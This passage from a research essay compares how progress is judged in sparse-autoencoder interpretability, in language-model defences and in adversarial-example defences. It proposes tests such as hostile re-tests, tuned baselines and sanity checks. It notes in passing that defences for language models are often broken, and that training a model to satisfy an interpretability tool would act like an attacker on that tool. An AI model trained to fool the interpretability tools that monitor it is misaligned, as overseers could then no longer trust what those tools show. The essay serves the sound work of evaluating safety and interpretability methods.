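where x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the z values to zero. An autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B might have 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 of them active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, such as baseball, and use a language model to label it from the texts that activate it.

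Sparse autoencoders became a popular interpretability method in 2023. Nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, so researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed the model's activations and how easy their features were to label. An autoencoder can do well on both measures without being useful for anything else.

### Against simple probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on the practical task of training probes. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. The team collected 113 datasets of such questions and trained some probes on autoencoder features and others directly on the activations.

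One study simulated a researcher who tries several kinds of probe, keeps whichever does best on held-out data and then tests it on new examples, and compared the results with and without autoencoder probes among the choices. With plenty of data, the researcher would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result would have been slightly worse. Autoencoders didn't help on average with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either. One autoencoder feature recognised "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not respond to its French translation at all.

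A 2024 report had found a small advantage for autoencoders on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how a weak baseline could produce such an advantage. When both kinds of probe used only the last word or word fragment of each text, the autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Their share rose to 19.6% when they could use the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use it too. Newer training methods had likewise lost some or all of their lead over plain adversarial training once the older method also used early stopping.

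They also compared eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. This comparison is the closest thing here to the CIFAR-10 record. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The period was short, and the designers were mostly trying to improve other scores.

One useful feature responded to ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels in a standard grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of those labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature beat an ordinary probe by a wide margin, but an ordinary probe could also have drawn attention to the bad labels.

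Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two of the researchers on this study, had helped build Gemma Scope, the public set of autoencoders used for its main results. Researchers who built defences against adversarial examples seldom tried this hard to show that their own defences did not work.

### Against simply asking the model

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether autoencoders could detect a concept in a text and steer a model towards it. To steer with an autoencoder, a researcher strengthens one feature as the model writes. A judge model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. The detection score is the chance that a text containing the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

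| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Counting words in the text | – | 0.914 |
| Autoencoder, published feature labels | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder, features chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

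Difference in means is a very simple method. It averages the activations for texts that contain the concept and for texts that don't, then subtracts one average from the other. It still beat the autoencoders on both tasks. Even word counts, which don't use the language model's activations, detected concepts better than autoencoders with their published labels.

The last two rows suggest that many of the detection errors came from bad labels. Choosing features with labelled examples closed about 90% of the gap to difference in means, though it did not improve steering. The comparison also suits methods that start from a known concept, while the main attraction of autoencoders is that they might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

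Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results of its own in 2025 and gave autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

### The defenders' reply

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They matched features to the tags that people had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums and kept up to 50 of the best matches. They also filtered out features that scored poorly on a measure of steering ability from Arad et al. (2025), which had already defended autoencoders. With the remaining features, steering on several forums roughly matched the LoRA score from *AxBench* but was still worse than prompting.

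The result shows that some features steer much better than the original comparison suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on their own concepts. They used its score from the earlier paper, which had tested different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved as well. The same mistake made several variants of adversarial training look better than they were. Still, autoencoders scored nearly as well as prompting on the part of the metric that measures only whether the concept appears.

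They also say that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept. The improvement therefore seems more likely to come from better-chosen features than from better-chosen strengths.

Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage to the model. They think it has little use in a product but can help researchers check whether a feature does what its label describes.

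### Random networks that pass the tests

Autoencoders may find something real even if they perform worse than a baseline on one task. Researchers have tested this more directly by applying the usual scores to cases where there is little or nothing to find.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. The features found in the random copies, which had learned nothing about language, were often about as easy to label as those from the trained models, especially in the larger models. An earlier check on a tiny one-layer network had found a clear difference, so the small test case was misleading, as MNIST had been for image defences.

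Most features from the random copies responded to one word or a few, because even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represent more abstract concepts. The usual scores did not reflect this difference, but a simple measure of how many different words activate a feature did.

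Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, they allowed each feature's direction to move only a limited distance from its random starting point. The restricted autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
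| Ease of labelling | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Although described as "random", these autoencoders could still learn quite a lot. Their movable directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which left up to 36% of each direction's squared length free to change (1 − 0.8² = 0.36).

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% in an easier version of the test. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, though some designs are better at finding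 them.

### Safety scores that rise on their own

Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. Scores on these benchmarks rise when developers train a more capable model, even if no one has worked on safety.

This makes it easy to mistake more papers for progress. Suppose the best published safety score is 62, measured on last year's model. A new paper reports 70 with a new method on this year's model, which would have scored 69 without the method. The method contributed only one point of the eight-point increase.

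Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a better measure in this respect, because general improvements in image classification didn't raise the score by themselves.

### How close the comparison is

Defences against attacks on language models have the most in common with adversarial examples research. They face the same kind of opponent, their designers usually choose the tests, and outsiders have again found many of the results too optimistic. Reported results need the most caution when a defence must work against every possible input.

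Autoencoder research has the same weak baselines and convenient tests as adversarial examples research, even though nobody is trying to fool the autoencoders, so these habits don't depend on having an attacker. They did less damage in autoencoder research. Broken image defences often fell to almost 0% accuracy, whereas autoencoder probes usually lost to ordinary probes by a small margin. Most uses of interpretability need a method to work well on average, so a tool that sometimes fails can still be worth having. That would change if developers trained a model to satisfy an interpretability tool, because the training would act as an attacker.

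The comparison is weakest on diminishing returns. Researchers can track eight years of progress on CIFAR-10 with one score, measured on the same images with the same limit on perturbation size. Autoencoder researchers use several scores, and partly random autoencoders nearly match trained ones on four of them. Language-model researchers also keep changing the models they test, and a company may withdraw a closed model before anyone can repeat an experiment on it. Researchers therefore have no good way yet to tell how much another hundred papers would add to these fields.

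Interpretability researchers also corrected themselves sooner. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors more than three years after Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples, while the critical studies of autoencoders began to appear about 15 months after the method became popular in late 2023. Interpretability researchers could learn from the earlier field's mistakes, and Google DeepMind had released autoencoders that anyone could test.

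Autoencoder research has some positive results too. Kantamneni and colleagues list three earlier studies in which autoencoders helped with a concrete task. They helped remove bias from a classifier in one study and exposed unwanted features in a model that scores replies in another. In the third, they stopped a model from writing a certain kind of code better than the alternatives did when labelled data was scarce. Each study covered a single example, and the baselines varied in quality. Wu and colleagues' method, ReFT-r1, scored more than three times as high as autoencoders at steering and was among the best at detection, but it needs labelled examples and was tested on a benchmark they designed themselves.

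## Signs that separate added papers from added progress

No single score tracks progress on language-model defences or autoencoders the way robust accuracy does on CIFAR-10. A reader who wants to know whether a new paper in such a field adds anything has to look for other signs. The adversarial examples record suggests six tests:

1. **Hostile re-test:** someone with a motive to refute the claim tested the method after its authors had fixed it.
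2. **Tuned baseline:** the method beats a simple, well-tuned alternative that has the same data and computing power.
3. **Outside score:** the method improves a score that its authors did not choose.
4. **Sanity checks:** the result passes checks that it could have failed.
5. **Refutable claim:** the claim is precise enough for someone to show that it is false.
6. **Later use:** other researchers rely on the result or change course because of it.

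The evidence for these tests comes only from hindsight. Nobody has applied them to new papers and then waited to see which results lasted. Each test would also have been wrong about at least one well-known piece of work.

### A re-test by someone who hopes to refute the claim

Hostile re-tests have the best record of exposing false claims, since the three main studies refuted 30 of the 32 defences they tried. They can still miss a weakness that a better attacker would find later. They can also lead readers to dismiss a whole defence when part of it works. ME-Net, for example, failed its re-test, but training on its masked images did give a network some robustness.

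A re-tester may also refute a claim that nobody made. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand changes up to a total length of 1.5. An attacker who fools it with a longer change, spread thinly over every pixel, has learned something useful about the model but has not broken the defence.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said he needs two days to check one image defence. At that rate, checking 75 defences submitted to a conference would take him 150 days. That estimate probably applies only to defences with working code. Carlini and colleagues reported that, in the ICLR 2018 study, re-implementing the defences took five times longer than testing them. If each defence took ten days to re-implement and two to test, checking all 75 would take 900 days, or more than three and a half working years.

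A twelve-day re-test is far too much work for volunteer reviewers, but it takes only about 5% of a working year, so a funder who pays someone to spend a year on a new image defence could easily pay for a re-test too. Language-model defences are harder to check. Researchers have broken many of them, but Carlini doubts that anyone can tell in a couple of days whether one works.

### Baselines and outside scores

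Comparing new methods with a tuned baseline reveals which ones work but add little. This would have reduced the apparent gain from TRADES from about five points to two, and similarly reduced the gains from many lesser-known variants of adversarial training.

Kantamneni and colleagues were unusually careful in comparing autoencoder probes with other methods. They tested five alternatives, from simple regression to small neural networks, with ten settings for each. Over 113 datasets, that makes 5,650 combinations for the basic experiment alone. This was practical because probes are small. An equally thorough comparison of image defences would require training thousands of large networks.

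Kantamneni and colleagues also chose each probe on separate data before they looked at the test results, rather than picking the best autoencoder by its test score. Suppose 20 probes are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best will score about 1.9 points above the average, so a researcher who reports only that one will seem to have made progress.

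Even a careful comparison supports a narrower conclusion than its headline suggests. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) compares one such study with a more favourable one from the same year by Gallifant and others. The two studies combined activations across words differently, selected different features and used different baselines, so both results could be correct. The survey recommends a study that varies those choices while keeping the model, layer, data and tuning effort the same.

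A baseline comparison is worthless if the measurement is wrong. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training seemed to greatly improve robustness under the original paper's attack, but it reduced robustness under a proper one. A useful method can also look ineffective if the baseline gets better settings, as happened when Rice and colleagues re-examined TRADES.

An outside score deals with some of these problems because the authors don't control the attack or its settings. Of the 25 models tested with AutoAttack at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, the one with the highest published accuracy scored below Mądry and colleagues' 2018 model. Running such a test takes little more than computer time, but building a good one is much harder. AutoAttack arrived more than six years after Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples.

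The main weakness of an outside score is that people can beat the test without solving the problem. MeanSparse appeared to set a record of 75.28% until an attack designed for it removed the gain. A score also doesn't measure the value of work with a different aim. Cohen and colleagues' certificates would have looked like a failure on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, although their proof has outlasted most defences of its time.

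### Checks that could have failed

The five signs of gradient masking are sanity checks of this kind. Checking for them would have flagged thermometer encoding and Sabre, whose own published results each showed at least one sign, but not Parametric Noise Injection, which showed none of the five and still made its network less robust.

These checks take little work. Doubling the number of attack steps, to see whether accuracy falls further, only doubles the computing time. Searching for errors at random takes more computing time but no design work. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes to each of about a hundred images, which comes to tens of millions of classifications.

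Ilyas and colleagues built several such checks into their features experiment. The best known is the training set in which every dog was labelled "cat". They also trained five types of network on such a set. If their explanation was right, the types that learned most from the relabelled images should also be the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made on the original network, since learning from the images and being fooled both depend on picking up the same fragile features. The results followed this pattern.

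In their other main experiment, they built a training set on which ordinary training produced a fairly robust network. The robustness might have come from the way they processed the images, so they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. Training on the new set gave good accuracy on clean images but almost no robustness, which ruled out the processing as the cause.

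Interpretability researchers can use random choices in a similar way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains classifiers on 20 selected autoencoder features for tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. For comparison, it also trains classifiers on 20 randomly chosen active features and averages the results over five draws. If the random features did as well, the selection method would not be improving the classifiers.

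### Claims precise enough to be false

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a testable claim, that a defence achieves 90% accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than 0.031 (about 8/255) and the attacker has full access to the model. An attacker can refute it by producing enough adversarial images within that limit to bring accuracy below 90%. The claim fits in one sentence, but whoever makes it also has to specify every setting of the defence.

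A precise claim can still be false, and re-testers could refute so many defences because their claims were clear. The test would have caught claims that shift with the reader's assumptions, such as the one made for the input-transformation defence from ICLR 2018.

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) rebuilt each image before the network classified it. One of their two best methods discards about half the pixel values at random and fills the gaps with the smoothest image that fits the remaining pixels. The other, image quilting, replaces small patches with similar ones from a library of a million clean patches.

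One paper proposed defending a network by transforming its input images. It criticised earlier defences for failing once an attacker adapted, and aimed for one that would still work when the attacker had information about it. But the strongest attacker in its experiments knew the network's weights and didn't know that the defence would transform the images. The paper still describes the results at one point as robustness in the white-box setting, so a reader can't tell which attack would refute the claim.

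Explanations can be precise too. Ilyas and colleagues defined a feature f as useful if it agrees with the label y (1 or −1) on average, and as robust if it still does so after the worst change δ an attacker may make:

useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robust: average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

If a feature's average correlation with the correct label is 0.3 and an attacker can push it down to −0.2, the feature is useful but fragile. Because this definition was explicit, Goh could point out that it also covers a robust feature with a useless one mixed in, in one of the comments that Engstrom and colleagues collected. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but argued that their experiments ruled out such mixed features as an explanation of their results.

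A strict reader could still reject good work with this test. The features paper's title claims more than its experiments support, and anyone who judged the paper by its title would have dismissed a result that held up.

### Later use, and citations that mislead

Citation counts can mislead as a measure of later use, because a broken defence can collect citations for years. In early 2018, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' strongest defence to 0%, at the smallest perturbation size the original paper had considered. In November 2019, a passage on the same defence in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) listed its drawbacks as slower classification and lower accuracy on clean images. A month later, *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) described Guo and colleagues' two main transformations as effective.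 That survey concerned attackers who cannot see the model, against whom Guo and colleagues' results were strongest, but a reader choosing a defence could easily have been misled.

Other researchers had started building on the idea before the re-test. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (January 2018) proposed another way of altering images and identified Guo and colleagues' work as the closest to its own.

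A result's contribution to progress is better judged by whether any later result would fail if it were false than by how many papers cite it. For example, Carmon and colleagues' gain from unlabelled images depended on adversarial training, because the same images gave 0% robust accuracy without it. By contrast, a survey can list a defence without depending on whether the defence works.

Later use is also the slowest test. Every new paper fails it until other people have had time to use the work, and good results that they overlook fail it too.

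### The tests applied to four cases

The table shows how the tests apply to Guo and colleagues' defence, adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues proposed it, the features experiment, and autoencoders as a tool for training probes.

| Test | Input transformations | Adversarial training | Features experiment | Autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile re-test | Failed, 0% accuracy | Passed | Passed | No average gain |
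| Tuned baseline | Failed, unequal terms | Passed, but needs more computing | Does not apply | Failed |
| Outside score | None available | Passed, 44.04% under AutoAttack | Moved no leaderboard | Failed on 113 datasets |
| Sanity checks | Missing for an informed attacker | Passed | Passed | Weak |
| Refutable claim | Partly | Passed | Yes for the experiment, no for the title | Passed |
| Later use | Cited after it was broken | Passed | Passed | Mixed |

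Adversarial training is easy to recognize as progress. Athalye and colleagues note that its original evaluation included all of their checks for gradient masking, and their own attacks could not refute its claims. Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, but no amount of extra computation is known to make ordinary training robust.

Guo and colleagues reported that their input transformations achieved 51.51% accuracy against an attack called DeepFool, compared with 1.84% for a rival method, ensemble adversarial training. They acknowledged that their attacker did not know about part of the defence and that this worked in their favour. The two methods also used different networks. Against the one-step attack that the rival had trained on, the rival scored 69.15%, while the input transformations scored 49.52% at best.

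Here the tests give conflicting results about later use. The re-test deserves far more weight than the citations because it showed that the defence gave no protection against an attacker who knew about it, while the citations show that people read the paper.

The most important conflict between these signs concerns the features experiment, which didn't improve any leaderboard result. A funder who looked only at robust accuracy would have ranked it below MeanSparse, whose record wasn't real. But outsiders who doubted the experiment's result tested it thoroughly. Engstrom and colleagues report that some spent weeks on replications and new experiments, and that Nakkiran, who was sceptical at first, found the effect easy to reproduce under many different settings.

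Other researchers also built on the experiment. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered images that all had wrong labels and found that it could still classify ordinary test images. He concluded that the original experiment was a special case of learning from a model's errors. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) extended the idea of fragile features. This line of work changed what researchers believed about why classifiers fail, although it did not make any classifier more robust.

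The right tests depend on what a paper claims. A paper that claims better performance needs a re-test by people trying to break its method, a tuned baseline and an independent score. For a paper that offers an explanation, sanity checks and replication by sceptics matter much more. A team whose method fails could exploit this difference by presenting the work as insight instead. Reviewers can mostly prevent this by asking what result the explanation predicts that a rival explanation would not. Ilyas and colleagues had a good answer, because few people would have expected a network trained on mislabelled images of dogs to recognise dogs.

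The autoencoder column covers only one use of the method, probing. The negative result is more convincing because two of the testers had helped build the autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing because they wanted a real task on which success would be hard to fake, but they say they cannot rule out benefits on other tasks, so other proposed uses need separate tests.

### What a reader can see on the first day

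On the day a paper is published, a reader can check whether its claim is refutable, whether it reports sanity checks and whether the comparison with the baseline is fair. If a standard test exists, an outside score may also be available that day. Re-tests take longer. The papers on input transformations and the features experiment were each re-tested within about three months, but both were prominent. Researchers have broken or confirmed only a few dozen image defences in all, so most papers never get a hostile re-test.

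The early signs would have separated two of the four cases quite well. In November 2017, a careful reader of Guo and colleagues could have noticed three reasons for doubt:

- The attacker in the experiments did not know about the transformations.
- The paper presented randomness and the lack of a usable gradient as strengths, and both can hide errors from an attack without removing them.
- The accuracy of image quilting hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger, which can be a sign that the attack isn't working.

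Mądry and colleagues stated exactly what the attacker could do and restarted their attack 100,000 times on several images to check whether it had missed stronger adversarial examples.

Early signs are not always enough to tell whether a paper has made progress. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested came with an evaluation that looked very careful, which gave readers good reason to believe the defence worked. Tramèr and colleagues expected it to hold for the same reason, but they then broke it.

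Funders have a harder task because they decide before there is a paper to read. They can still ask applicants which baseline they will tune, which result would make them give up the idea, and who will try to break the finished method. An applicant who cannot answer the last question is likely to produce another untested claim.

### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini and colleagues published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* in February 2019 to make tests like these a normal part of the field. Its nine authors included people who had built defences, such as Mądry, and people who had broken them. They invited others to contribute and planned to update the text as new mistakes became common.

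Under the guidelines, authors should provide a threat model, adaptive attacks, and code with a trained model. Any secret a defence relies on must be easy to replace and impossible for an attacker to work out by querying the model. Authors who compare their method with an older one should use the re-tested figure. For example, if a defence was first reported at 99% and someone later reduced that to 80%, they should compare against 80%.

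Some of the best advice is to test the attack itself. An author can check that the attack breaks a deliberately vulnerable model, or that it succeeds with the defence's randomness switched off. If it fails either check, the attack is probably faulty. These checks give the author at least a rough idea of how strongly a failed attack suggests that the defence works.

However, the checklist includes little about baselines. It has no item on tuning the older method as carefully as the new one. The following year, Rice and colleagues and Pang and colleagues found that researchers had failed to do this. A paper could have met the guidelines and still reported a gain that came from better settings.

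Carlini and colleagues call the items on their evaluation checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some useless defence could satisfy them all, and note that Mądry and colleagues' defence, one of the strongest known, fails to satisfy them all. They warn readers against using the list to decide whether an evaluation is good enough.

By 2020 adaptive tests had become standard, which Tramèr and colleagues partly credit to the guidelines and similar efforts. The guidelines can't explain the whole rise, since a third of defences already had such tests in 2018. Releasing code also became normal.

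The quality of the tests improved much less, and all thirteen defences in the 2020 study fell short of their claims. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier attack papers were partly responsible. Those papers usually described only the final, successful attack, so readers didn't learn how anyone had found it. Many authors then reused the old attack on a new defence that needed a different one. Tramèr and colleagues therefore described their whole process for each defence, starting with their first guesses after reading its paper.

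The guidelines also did not change how many researchers re-tested published defences. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that re-evaluated old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. They thought re-evaluation would remain valuable even if every author followed all of their advice. A checklist can get authors to run an adaptive attack on their own defence without giving them a reason to want the attack to succeed.

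### Could strict tests kill good ideas?

Adversarial training might not have survived strict tests in its early years. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network on a one-step attack in 2014 and measured its robustness with the same attack. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing this way, because a weak form of adversarial training can resist the one-step attack by masking the gradient. A reviewer who insisted on a re-test by someone trying to break the defense might have rejected the idea three years before Mądry and colleagues made it work.

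A common view is that an immature idea can be published with a smaller claim. Goodfellow and colleagues could truthfully say that their training reduced errors under one particular attack. Cascade adversarial training claimed only 16% accuracy, and that claim held up when re-tested, so later researchers knew what they were starting from.

Guo and colleagues could have claimed only that their input transformations stop attackers who do not know about them. That claim would have been correct, because Athalye and colleagues reproduced the reported accuracy of over 60% when they ran the original attacks.

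But it might not have been published. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to study an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and regard stopping one as the bare minimum. Carlini has also complained that reviewers reject sound papers with modest aims and accept implausible ones. An author who honestly reports 16% may lose a conference place to one who reports 80%. The reply therefore works only if reviewers accept small claims, which reviewers in this field often didn't do.

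Reviewers could reasonably accept a new idea that performs poorly while insisting that the reported number be right. From a weak but accurate result, the next researcher can see how much the idea still needs to improve. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training was reported at 80%, but the true figure was at most 30%. A researcher who believed the reported figure could have spent months improving something that made the model worse.
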